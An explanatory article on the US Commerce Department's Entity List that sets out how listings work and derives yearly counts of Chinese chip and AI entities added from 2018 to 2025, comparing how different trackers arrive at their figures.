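# Chinese chip and AI entities added to the US Entity List each year, 2018–2025

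## What the Entity List is and how a company gets on it

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign parties to which exports of specified US items need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs controls on commercial exports, keeps the list as a supplement to its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The listed entities include companies, universities, police bureaus and individuals. The Chinese entities include the telecoms group Huawei (added in 2019), the contract chipmaker SMIC (2020) and the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, or YMTC (2022).

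A yearly count of Chinese chip and AI additions shows how many organisations in those fields the United States has restricted by name, and when. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls some products for China as a whole. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing chips, or the equipment for making them, to any Chinese buyer, listed or not. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, a BIS note from July 2024, describes the Entity List as a backstop to those country-wide controls. The list extends the licence requirement to less advanced technology, but only for the parties on it.

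### The legal effect of a listing

Most everyday American goods can go to most Chinese buyers without a licence. Once BIS lists a company, exporters need a licence for the items specified in its entry, usually "all items subject to the EAR". That phrase covers nearly everything of US origin, from lasers to office laptops, and some goods made abroad. The requirement applies to direct shipments, re-exports from a third country and transfers within a country, even if the listed company is only a middleman in the sale.

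Exporters also lose nearly all licence exceptions, which otherwise let them export without applying for a licence. The licence requirement has small gaps. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's section on national security and foreign policy listings allows companies to release certain less sensitive technology and software to a listed party without a licence if the release is for work on technical standards.

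BIS sets a review policy for each entry, which determines how hard it is to get a licence. Most listed parties face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Others get case-by-case review for some or all items. Sichuan University gets it for all items, and BIS has approved components for treatments of tumours and infectious diseases at the university's hospital. SMIC's applications also get case-by-case review, but with stringent limits on anything that would help it produce advanced chips (for logic chips, roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation and beyond).

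For some entities, BIS adds a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that nearly all the world's chips are made on production lines that use US tools or software. A foreign factory that could otherwise supply a listed company without US permission may therefore need a US licence.

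The two versions of the rule in BIS's section on these listings attach to an entity through a numbered footnote in its entry:

- Footnote 1 is the version that BIS wrote for Huawei. Licence exceptions remain available for the foreign-made goods it covers, if the seller meets their conditions, and BIS reviews goods for telecom equipment below the 5G level case by case.
- Footnote 4 covers foreign-made goods where the entity is a party to the sale, and also goods that will go into developing or producing any part, component or equipment that the entity makes, buys or orders. BIS applied this version in October 2022 to 28 Chinese supercomputing entities that were already on the list.

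A count of additions misses the October 2022 change, which tightened restrictions on 28 entities already on the list and added no new ones. It also counts each new entity as one, whether the listing is strict or mild. BIS added 36 Chinese entities in December 2022 but put only 21 of them under a foreign direct product rule. CNAS describes those 21 as major AI chip developers with close government ties. YMTC, the best-known company in the batch, was not among them.

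### How many licences BIS grants

A listing is not a complete ban, because BIS and its partner agencies can still approve licences. From January 2018 to December 2023 they dealt with 3,934 licence applications involving listed parties in China, according to a July 2024 BIS note prompted by a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned without action the other 1,293, worth $545 billion. Approvals therefore made up about two thirds of the applications by number but only about 38 percent by value.

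The dollar figures are exporters' advance estimates of how much they will ship under a licence, not actual exports. A licence generally lasts four years, and many go partly unused. The approval rate is higher than it would be if companies applied for every potential sale, because they can read the review policy beforehand and mostly apply when they have a decent chance. Nobody knows how often companies gave up a sale without applying.

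Huawei and SMIC also have a large effect on the data. Applications involving listed Chinese parties rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, and BIS attributes much of the rise to those two companies and the volume of trade they brought under the licence requirement. Approvals in 2021 were worth $222 billion, about two thirds of the six-year total. Some of the approvals for Huawei covered everyday goods such as exercise equipment, office furniture and touchpad sensors, which needed a licence only because the foreign direct product rule covered so much ordinary trade. The figures show that listed companies can still receive goods, but they are a poor guide to what a small chip designer facing a presumption of denial can expect.

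### From proposal to publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A rule that took effect on 21 August 2008 expanded the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, though the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) dates this change to June 2007.

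The wider grounds allow officials to list a chip foundry or an AI developer with no connection to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials must have good reason, based on "specific and articulable facts", to think that the entity has taken part in activities covered by these grounds, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so in future. BIS's examples include supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons in ways that harm US interests, and obstructing an end-use check, which is a visit by US officials to see where exported goods have ended up. The examples are illustrative, and none mentions semiconductors or AI. US persons cannot be listed.

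The decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. The procedure, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, runs as follows:

1. Any member agency sends the chair a proposal to add an entity.
2. The chair circulates the proposal, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.
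3. A majority is enough to add an entry. To remove or modify one, the committee must be unanimous.
4. An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.
5. BIS drafts the change and publishes it as a listing rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

The committee's voting rules make it easier to add a company than to remove one, because a single agency can block a removal but an addition needs only a majority vote.

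A final decision by the committee counts as clearance from every member agency, so no further interagency review is needed before publication, but publication does not always follow. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (June 2026), the committee approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but Commerce had published none of these additions. One of Reuters' sources said that at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling had gone through the committee and were awaiting listing. These accounts come from unnamed officials or people close to the process, and BIS did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. If they are right, a count based on published rules can lag well behind the government's judgement of who is a risk. Publication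 is still the right event to count, because the restrictions bind exporters only once BIS publishes them.

BIS states its grounds in the listing rule, often in a sentence or two for a whole group of entities. *Revisions to the Entity List* (Federal Register, 2025), for example, lists one group partly for supporting China's "military-civil fusion" efforts, the state strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A licence is required to supply any of these entities with any item subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. The rule also lists a Pakistani company for contributing to a ballistic missile programme, so a rule's total can include entities that are not Chinese.

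### The parts of an entry

Each row of the list has five columns in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2020): country, entity, licence requirement, licence review policy and Federal Register citation. One chip-related example is the November 2026 entry for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. BIS listed it over export-control concerns, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed is not a Chinese entry, but the columns are the same for every country.

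The entry's **country**, which BIS calls the destination, is Singapore, so the entry counts toward Singapore's total. The rule covered seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and none in China, so it adds nothing to a count of Chinese entities, although it concerns the diversion of advanced chips.

**Name.** Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. The related company Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. has an entry of its own, under Thailand.

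BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias for both this company and the Thai company, so a search for "7Road" will return two entities.

An entry's addresses follow the name and aliases in the same column, and help exporters tell a listed company from others with the same name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also list an address without a name if several listed entities share it or if BIS does not know the name of the company there. The restrictions then apply to every entity that uses the address.

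**Licence requirement.** All items subject to the EAR.

**Licence review policy.** Presumption of denial.

**Federal Register citation.** This column cites the listing rule by volume, page and date. BIS filed the Megaspeed rule on 23 November 2026 for publication on 25 November, and news of it was out on the day of filing. Around New Year, a similar gap can move an entity from one year to the next. The rule with the military-civil fusion grounds appeared on 6 January 2025 under a document number that begins with 2024.

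Megaspeed's row on the Entity List does not include BIS's reason for listing the company. The row cites the rule in which BIS gave the reason, a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place, and the legal test did not require it to.

### Other US lists of Chinese companies

Several other lists cover some of the same companies, and their totals often appear in discussions of the Entity List. The Commerce and Treasury figures below are CNAS's, from March 2023, and the Pentagon figure is from Jamison (2026), *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*.

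| List | Department | Effect | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Exporters need a licence for specified items | 603 (March 2023) |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | US persons may not deal with the party at all | 398 (March 2023) |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | US persons may not trade the company's public securities | 68 (March 2023) |
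| Chinese military companies list | Defense (War) | The department may not contract with the company | 188 (June 2026) |

The headline of Jamison's article gives 188 as the number of additions, while the text gives it as the size of the whole list. The Pentagon's list and the Entity List differ in membership as well as size. For example, CXMT was on the Pentagon's list in June 2026 while its Entity List entry was still awaiting publication, so an exporter could sell it anything the country-wide controls allowed.

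BIS also runs the Unverified List, which is in the same part of the regulations as the Entity List. It covers parties whose good faith BIS has not been able to confirm, typically because an end-use check did not happen. If the host government keeps obstructing a check on an unverified party, the End-User Review Committee may treat that as grounds for adding the party to the Entity List, even when the obstruction is outside the party's control.

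The Treasury's SDN list also treats subsidiaries differently, which makes the two lists' totals hard to compare. An SDN designation automatically covers every company in which the designated party holds 50 percent or more. For now, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict on the Entity List. Its own 50 percent rule, the affiliates rule of September 2025, is suspended until 10 January 2027. A corporate group that appears once on the SDN list can therefore account for dozens of Entity List entries.

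## Counting the Chinese entities in a listing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually gives a total at the top of a listing rule, but that total is often not the number of Chinese companies new to the list. In *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (November 2024), BIS added 40 entities under 42 entries, plus four addresses under four more entries. It placed 11 of those 46 entries under China, covering seven companies and four addresses with no company name. The same rule changed 52 entries that were already on the list, most of them Chinese. The number of Chinese additions is therefore seven if only companies are counted and 11 if addresses are included. Mistaking the changed entries for additions could give a count above 50.

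### 1. Unit: entities, entries or parent companies

An entity is one company, institute or person named on the list, and an entry is one row of the list under one country. Most entities have one entry, but some have more. In the November 2024 rule, BIS listed Analog Technology Limited under both China and India, and a Turkish company under both Turkey and Malaysia, so the rule's 40 entities have 42 entries. BIS can also put several companies into a single entry, as it did with Huawei.

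The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the Huawei group in three rounds. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), published in May of that year, added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) added 46 more affiliates in August. A year later, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added the last 38, mostly cloud-computing units and "OpenLab" sites.

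| What is counted | May 2019 | August 2019 | August 2020 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities in all countries | 69 | 46 | 38 | 153 |
| Entities in mainland China and Hong Kong | 42 | 22 | 10 | 74 |
| New entries for mainland China and Hong Kong | 42 | 3 | 10 | 55 |
| Parent companies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The figures for each rule in the first row are BIS's own. The rest are tallies of the names printed in the rules.

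The three counts differ most in August 2019. BIS gave three of Huawei's Chinese affiliates their own entries and added 19 others to Huawei's existing entry under China. It also moved three affiliates that it had listed separately in May into the Huawei entry. The number of entries under China therefore stayed the same, although BIS had restricted 22 more Huawei affiliates there.

Counting parent companies is reasonable. BIS listed Huawei's affiliates, which include a small-loan company and a training school in Shenzhen, mainly because Huawei might use them to get around its own listing. For a reader who wants to know how many separate Chinese technology groups the United States has targeted, a count of one is more informative than a count of 74.

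One reason to count entities rather than parent companies is that each listed name has a legal effect. While the affiliates rule is suspended, each listed affiliate (a subsidiary or related company named in its own right) extends the restrictions. Counting parent companies also requires research into who owns each entity. Huawei's affiliates are easy to identify because BIS describes them as such, but BIS often does not state who owns the companies in a rule. CNAS counts each listed subsidiary as a separate addition.

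Entities are the better unit for a yearly series, as long as the text identifies any group that makes up much of a year's total. Huawei alone accounts for 64 of the Chinese entities added in 2019 and 10 of those added in 2020.

### 2. Country: address or nationality

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts entries by where the entity is located, regardless of who owns it. For most rules, counting by ownership instead of address changes the total by one or two. BIS's press release on the December 2022 additions, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), describes the 36 entities as primarily in China, with one in Japan. The company in Japan is a subsidiary of YMTC, which BIS listed in the same rule. The rule therefore added 35 Chinese entities by address and 36 by the parent's nationality, which is the method used when the batch is described as "36 Chinese entities".

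Taiwan raises the same question because the Bureau of Industry and Security lists it under a separate heading. The agency's March 2025 rule, *Additions to the Entity List*, added 11 entities under China and one under Taiwan. Counting by address gives 11 Chinese entities, but counting by nationality would first require finding out who owns the Taiwanese company.

The difference is much larger for Huawei. More than half of its listed entities, 79 of the 153, have addresses outside China, in places such as Bolivia, Madagascar and Switzerland, and count as Chinese only by the nationality of their parent.

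The nationality of a company's owners is closer to what most people mean by a Chinese company, but using it would exclude some companies with addresses in China. In October 2025, for example, BIS listed a trading company in China owned by Arrow Electronics, an electronic components distributor based in Colorado. Ownership can also change or be hard to trace, whereas anyone can check an address against the list, so the address is the safer basis for the count. A company with entries in China and another country, such as Analog Technology Limited, counts once as Chinese.

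#### Hong Kong before December 2020

Until December 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Hong Kong separately from China, so a company with addresses in both places had two entries. BIS's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) merged the Hong Kong entries into the China section, effective 23 December, after a July executive order directed agencies to end Hong Kong's separate treatment. BIS had begun the change in August, when it put Huawei's Hong Kong cloud unit under the China heading.

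Merging the Hong Kong entries into the China section lengthened that section without restricting any new entities. A count based only on the China heading would miss companies that BIS listed under Hong Kong before the merger, including six Huawei affiliates added in May 2019.

The consistent approach is to include Hong Kong in every year and to count a company with two entries once. CNAS does this in its reports and also includes Macau. Its downloadable data keep both entries for a company listed twice, so counting the rows for 2018 to 2020 can give a higher number than CNAS published from the same data.

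Removing every duplicate name would undercount the entities. In May 2019 BIS listed a Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. in Shenzhen and a Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd. in Hong Kong. BIS counted the Hong Kong company as one of the 68 affiliates, so the two are separate entities and the total for that rule is 42. A spreadsheet set to drop duplicates would probably give 41. The November 2024 rule has a similar pair, Woke Trading H.K. Limited and Woke Trading Hongkong Limited, which BIS also counts as two.

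### 3. Addresses without names

BIS began listing addresses without company names in June 2024, starting with eight in Hong Kong (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression*, 2024).

The target was shell companies, which can change their names faster than BIS can list them. Hillary Hess, who directed the agency's regulatory policy division, told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that this had been a problem since she arrived 36 years earlier. The firms that rent addresses to shell companies are hard to list by name because they usually do not appear in export paperwork, and the seller may never have heard of them.

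In August 2024, BIS listed Addresses 09 and 10 under China and one address under Turkey (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). It added Addresses 12 to 15 under China in November. With the earlier listings, these rules account for 14 Chinese addresses. The numbering implies that Address 11 was added between August and November, which fits CNAS's count of 15 for the year.

An address-only entry might stand for one company or for fifty. One argument for counting these entries is that BIS uses them in place of names it might otherwise have listed one by one, so leaving them out understates how much it did. But nobody outside the government knows how many companies are behind each address, and two of the first eight are overlapping suites on the same floor of one Kowloon office building. The restrictions can also be lighter than for a named company. For the four addresses from November 2024,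 exporters need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List and some other specified goods, not for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

CNAS counted the 15 Chinese addresses separately from the 59 Chinese "persons" (individuals and entities) that BIS listed in 2024 for supporting Russia's war effort. Adding the addresses to its total of 263 Chinese persons for the year would give 278, about 6 percent more. They do not affect a count of chip and AI entities, because an address has no sector and BIS tied all 15 to the shipment of sensitive goods to Russia.

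### 4. Changes to existing entries, and dates

BIS often uses a listing rule to update older entries as well. In August 2020, for example, it added three aliases and six addresses to existing Huawei entries. These updates help exporters recognise companies that are already listed, so they do not belong in a count of additions.

Some more serious changes also add no entities to the list. In a November 2024 rule, BIS added 40 entities and applied a foreign direct product rule to 49 others that it had listed in October 2023. Every company in the November rule with "Semiconductor" in its name is among those 49, so a keyword search for chip companies would wrongly count them in 2024 instead of 2023.

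Press releases can also mix additions with other measures. On the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the 36 additions of December 2022, it published a second rule that moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List. It also said it was removing 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List, which doesn't affect the Entity List count. BIS also announced tighter terms for two Chinese entities listed since 2018, but its summary of the first rule gives three revised Chinese entries, so changes to existing entries are also better taken from the rule than from the press release.

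The 19 affiliates that BIS listed under Huawei's existing entry in August 2019 count as additions, because BIS calls them additional entities and exporters needed no licence to supply them before that rule. The alias that BIS gave Huawei in the same rule does not count as an addition.

#### Effective date or publication date

A yearly count can use either a listing rule's effective date, when exporters must start to comply, or its publication date, when the rule appears in the Federal Register. In the three Huawei rules and the March 2025 rule, the effective date came two to five days before the publication date. None of these gaps crosses a New Year, so either date gives the same yearly count.

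The effective date is the stronger choice legally, and BIS itself describes Huawei as listed "effective May 16, 2019", five days before publication. But the publication date is easier to check, because every entry cites it and readers can use it to trace the entity back to its rule. The count should therefore use the publication date throughout.

The Federal Register page is the best source for a rule's publication date. In a rule published on 12 November 2025, BIS gave the publication date as "10/12/25" in the citation for the revised entry. In American date order, that is 12 October, a month too early.

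### 5. Removals: gross or net

A gross count includes every entity BIS added during the year, while a net count subtracts those it removed. The two counts can differ even for a single company within a few weeks, as they did for Arrow Electronics in autumn 2025.

On 8 October 2025 BIS issued a rule adding 29 entries (26 entities and three addresses), according to the trade website International Trade Insights. Nineteen of the entries were in China. They included Arrow China Electronics Trading Co., Ltd. and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd., which had six aliases. Freifeld of Reuters reported that BIS listed them for facilitating the sale of US components found in drones used by Iran-backed groups such as the Houthis.

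Arrow announced later that month that the government was reversing the restrictions. According to a Reuters story carried by NewsX, the company also said that Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) was not its affiliate, but that the six aliases under that entry were. Its spokesman had called the Hong Kong company a subsidiary when BIS listed it.

The formal removal took effect on 10 November. BIS removed the mainland company and the six aliases but kept the entry for Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong). It cited new information about how the companies were related, and their commitments to improve export compliance.

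The Arrow listings therefore add two Chinese entities to the gross count for 2025 and one to the net count. Counting names would be less accurate, because the eight names BIS listed and the seven it removed include aliases, which do not count as entities.

Net counts, which subtract removals, are right for the total on the list at a given date. For yearly additions, they mix decisions from different years, since removing a company listed in 2019 would lower the figure for 2025. They would also leave out Arrow's mainland company, which BIS restricted for about a month. Gross counts give a mistake that BIS quickly corrected the same weight as a listing that lasts for years. It is better to count gross additions and mention large or quick removals in the text.

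An entity can lose its separate entry without leaving the Entity List. In August 2019, BIS moved three Huawei affiliates into their parent's entry and described this in the legal text as "removing three Chinese entities" from the China section. All three stayed under the same restrictions.

### 6. Ownership and the affiliates rule

The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extends a listed entity's restrictions to any company in which that entity holds a stake of at least 50 percent. The rule adds no entries to the list, but it could change the number of restricted companies far more than any listing rule.

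According to CNAS, WireScreen, a provider of data on Chinese businesses, estimated that the number of Chinese parties under Entity List restrictions could rise from roughly 1,300 to over 20,000. This estimate covers all parties restricted at one time, so it is not comparable with the number added in a year. It also depends on how well WireScreen can trace ownership. Exporters would have to trace ownership themselves because the additional companies would not appear on the list.

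The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. China responded with sweeping export controls on rare earth elements, and the two governments agreed in October 2025 to suspend both measures. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, according to *New Updates for 13-Nov-2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. BIS removed the Arrow companies the same day.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but days before that the Bureau of Industry and Security filed an extension to 10 January 2027. The bureau said it would consider the public comments on the rule in future rulemaking, so the rule could still change before it returns.

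A count that included companies covered through ownership would have risen sharply in September 2025 and fallen in November, even though the list itself hardly changed. It would also rest on a private estimate. Leaving these companies out is the only way to keep the series consistent. If the ownership rule returns, however, BIS would have less reason to name subsidiaries one by one, as it did with Huawei, and yearly additions could fall while the restrictions covered more companies.

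### The counting rule

The yearly additions of Chinese entities follow from these choices:

1. Count every entity that BIS names as new, including listed affiliates and companies placed inside an existing entry. Count each one once, however many entries it has.
2. Treat an entity as Chinese if its entry is under China, Hong Kong or Macau. Leave out Taiwan and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
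3. Report address-only entries separately.
4. Ignore changes to entities already on the list, and use the year in which the Federal Register published the rule.
5. Do not subtract removals.
6. Leave out companies covered only through the affiliates rule.

Published totals that follow a different counting rule keep their own labels. The table applies the counting rule to the listing rules discussed above, except Huawei's. The last column shows the count tallied from the names or country totals for each listing rule.

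| Listing rule | Total additions, all countries | Chinese entities |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 36 entities | 35 |
| June 2024 | 5 entities, 8 addresses | 4 |
| November 2024 | 40 entities, 4 addresses | 7 |
| March 2025 | 12 entities | 11 |
| October 2025 | 26 entities, 3 addresses | 16 to 19, depending on how many of the addresses are in China |

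## Yearly totals from 2018 to 2025 and why trackers disagree

By CNAS's count, BIS added 263 Chinese entities to the Entity List in 2024, slightly more than the 259 it added during Donald Trump's entire first term.

CNAS data are the best basis for a yearly series because CNAS explains its method, which is close to the counting rule above. Its reports do not give a Chinese total for every year, so several rows in this table are ranges calculated from its percentages and running totals.

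| Year | Chinese entities added | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No separate figure | Part of the 259 that CNAS gives for Trump's first term |
| 2019 | At least 91 | Own tally: 64 Huawei entities from the listing rules, plus 27 that CNAS describes in an October rule |
| 2020 | No separate figure | Part of the same 259 |
| 2021 | 77 to 85 | Derived from CNAS's total for the Biden administration; starts on 20 January |
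| 2022 | 66 to 70 | Derived from CNAS: 13 percent of 524 |
| 2023 | 152 to 156 | Derived from CNAS: 33 percent of 467 |
| 2024 | 263 | Published by CNAS |
| 2025 | 116 to 135 | Derived from CNAS: 95 under Trump, plus 21 to 40 under Biden |

### How the ranges work

For 2022 and 2023, CNAS gives the total number of additions for all countries and China's share as a whole percentage. China's share in 2022 was 13 percent of 524, which means 66 to 70 entities, allowing for rounding. The same calculation gives 152 to 156 for 2023. CNAS also counts 303 Chinese additions under Joe Biden through the end of 2023, so subtracting the 2022 and 2023 ranges leaves 77 to 85 for 2021. This range excludes any entities the Trump administration added in January 2021.

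The 2025 range is wide because the exact number of Chinese additions in Biden's last weeks is unclear. CNAS counts 40 additions from all countries in that period and describes most of them as Chinese persons involved in AI research or semiconductors, so at least 21 were Chinese. The Chinese additions probably include many of the 16 entities that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in January 2025, a group that includes AI companies such as Sophgo.

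Totals for 2018 and 2020 are harder to determine. The total of 259 covers January 2017 to January 2021, an average of about 65 a year, but the yearly numbers were uneven. In January 2026, CNAS released a row-level file that covers 2017 to 2025. Applying the counting rule above to that file gives the total for each year, as long as the file includes the 19 Huawei affiliates inside Huawei's own entry.

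CNAS's report on 2023 gives 78 "China-related designations", about half the number in the table. That figure seems to include only the entities that BIS listed over China's own conduct, such as its military programmes or repression in Xinjiang. CNAS separately counts 60 entities in China that helped Russia evade controls, and says that most of the 29 entities tied to Pakistan's missile and nuclear programmes were also in China. Adding 78, 60 and at least 15 gives 153 or more, which fits the 33 percent share. Using 78 as the total for Chinese entities would make 2023 look like an ordinary year.

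CNAS also sometimes corrects its data. Its 2024 total for all countries rose from 520 to 523 in its next yearly report, and its 2023 total rose from 467 to 468. The newer report also gives an average of 507 a year for 2022 to 2024, which is possible only if the 2022 and 2023 totals together rose by another five to seven. CNAS says the corrections leave its conclusions unchanged. Because of these small corrections, a difference of two or three between two CNAS figures is not worth explaining.

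### The rules behind the high years

**2019.** Huawei accounts for 64 of the Chinese additions, made under rules in May and August. In October, BIS listed the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and 19 of its subsidiary bodies over the repression of Uyghurs, along with the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision and six other technology companies, according to CNAS. These three rules add up to the table's minimum of 91. Most of the 91 are Huawei affiliates or police bodies, so the year's total is a poor measure of how many independent technology companies BIS restricted.

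Russia's war in Ukraine explains much of the rise in 2023. BIS listed 60 Chinese entities for helping Russia evade controls, well over a third of the year's total, and added many of them in a single October rule. A separate rule that month listed 13 entities in connection with advanced chips used to develop AI.

CNAS attributes 132 of the 263 additions in 2024 to China's advanced semiconductor industry, 59 to support for Russia's war and 55 to other parts of China's military modernisation. An entity can count under more than one reason. CNAS's running total for the Biden administration was 303 at the end of 2023 and, according to its October 2024 report, 412 on 30 August 2024, so roughly 109 additions came in the first eight months and 154 in the last four. The later additions came mainly from a December rule that BIS issued alongside wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

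BIS added comparatively few Chinese entities in 2022, although it listed more entities from all countries than in any earlier year. Russia accounted for 71 percent of that year's listings. The December rule that included YMTC added 35 of the 66 to 70 Chinese entities.

### What the other trackers count

Most of the other trackers measure something slightly different. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, has a count by presidency, which the Japanese bank MUFG has charted. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) dataset is most useful for its sector labels. Global Trade Alert is a database of government trade measures, so its natural unit is the listing rule, and a rule with one name can count as much as a rule with a hundred.

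Rhodium Group (2024), a research firm, counts new Chinese additions each quarter across more than 50 sanctions and warning lists. Its total for April to June 2024 was 198, about four times the 47 additions to the Entity List alone. Another 96 were additions to Treasury's SDN list.

Harvard's Belfer Center manually sorted the entities in the Commerce Department's raw data by country, sector and year of addition. The list then had nearly 1,200 entities across all countries. If the raw data were a copy of the list on one date, as seems likely, the yearly figures would leave out any entities that BIS had already removed.

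BIS's annual reports use the US government's fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. BIS has published several of its biggest China rules between October and December, so they count toward the next fiscal year. The Xinjiang rule of October 2019 belongs to fiscal year 2020, the YMTC rule of December 2022 to fiscal 2023, and the chip rule of December 2024 to fiscal 2025. In a fiscal-year series, the 2024 peak would largely move to 2025.

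In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, Koren and Spicher (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) measure the time between additions. From 2018 to 2024, BIS added entities every 35 days on average. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offers guidance on reading BIS data. Neither source is a yearly series of Chinese additions.

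| Tracker | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chinese entities and individuals added, including each named subsidiary | 259 in Trump's first term |
| Bloomberg Government | Chinese entities added, by presidency | About 305 in Trump's first term |
| Rhodium Group | Chinese additions to more than 50 lists, by quarter | 47 from the Entity List in April to June 2024 |
| Belfer Center | Entities by country, sector and year of addition | Nearly 1,200, all countries |
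| Koren and Spicher | Days between additions, all countries | 35 on average, 2018 to 2024 |
| WireScreen | Chinese parties under restrictions at one time | About 1,300 in 2025 |

### Trump's first term: 259 or 305

Bloomberg Government's figure for Trump's first term is about 46 higher than CNAS's, and Huawei probably explains 19 of that difference. The three Huawei rules added 55 new entries, or 74 entities including the 19 affiliates listed inside Huawei's own entry. CNAS counts 55 Huawei companies in China among the entities that BIS listed for evading controls on Iran, so it seems to have treated the 19 affiliates as part of Huawei. Counting them separately would raise its total from 259 to 278.

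Entities listed under both China and Hong Kong may account for some of the remaining 27. CNAS merges these double listings, which date from before December 2020, so a tracker that counted both entries would get a higher number only for the Trump years. If CNAS's data file has about 27 more Chinese rows for Trump's term than the published 259, double listings are the likely explanation.

Bloomberg Government probably counts by address as well, at least for Huawei. BIS listed 79 Huawei affiliates abroad during Trump's term, and adding them all to CNAS's count would give 338, well above Bloomberg Government's 305. Those affiliates therefore don't explain the difference between the two totals.

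Only CNAS's treatment of Hong Kong is documented. The Huawei explanation is an inference from matching numbers, though a fairly strong one. CNAS's total for Trump's first term also changed, from 260 in June 2024 to 259 that October, after it corrected an error in how it handled parent companies and subsidiaries.

### The total on the list: 714, over 1,000 or 1,300

Published counts of Chinese entities on the list at one time vary even more widely. One count for April 2024 was 714, and reports at the end of 2025 put the number at more than 1,000. The yearly additions support an increase of nearly 300 in under two years.

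CNAS's running totals imply about 154 Chinese additions from September to December 2024, and BIS added at least 116 more in 2025. Adding these to the April 2024 count of 714 gives a minimum of 984, which leaves out everything BIS added between April and August 2024. The maximum is 1,112, which assumes that all 263 of the 2024 additions came after the April count and that 2025 was at the top of its range. "More than 1,000" is therefore consistent with this range, unless BIS removed many Chinese entities in the meantime.

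The result is higher when the calculation starts from CNAS's own total of 603 Chinese persons on the list, from data running to December 2022. Adding the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives 1,134 to 1,157, without subtracting removals. By the same method, the list had about 757 Chinese entities at the start of 2024, some 40 more than the 714 reported that April. The two totals must follow different counting rules or treat removals differently, so a trend that starts with one and ends with the other would be unreliable.

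WireScreen's figure of roughly 1,300 is about 150 higher again. A likely reason is that WireScreen specialises in corporate ownership and may count companies outside China that belong to Chinese groups. Huawei's foreign affiliates alone would add 79. The 19 affiliates inside Huawei's entry and the 15 address-only entries of 2024 could add another 34, bringing the total to around 1,250 or 1,270. Foreign subsidiaries of other Chinese groups could make up the rest. The date can't explain the gap, because WireScreen made its estimate for the affiliates rule of September 2025 and BIS added few Chinese entities after that.

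This explanation is based on arithmetic and guesswork. CNAS, which cites the estimate, describes it only as the number of Chinese persons subject to Entity List restrictions. The safest statement is that the number of Chinese entities on the list passed 1,000 by the end of 2025 under most ways of counting.

### The halt since October 2025

After the October 2025 rule that included the Arrow companies, BIS stopped adding entities from any country. By 26 June 2026 it had gone eight months without an addition, the longest gap since 2008, according to Koren and Spicher. They link the gap to the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan in October 2025, after which the Commerce Department paused export-control actions affecting China.

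In June 2026, DeepSeek, CXMT and the other companies that the committee had approved in 2025 were still waiting to be listed, according to Reuters. Adding 75 Chinese listings, the minimum that one source gave for chips and AI, would have raised the 2025 total to roughly 190 to 210, the highest after 2024 among the years with a usable figure.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced US chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department had spent more than a year considering whether to add CXMT to the Entity List.

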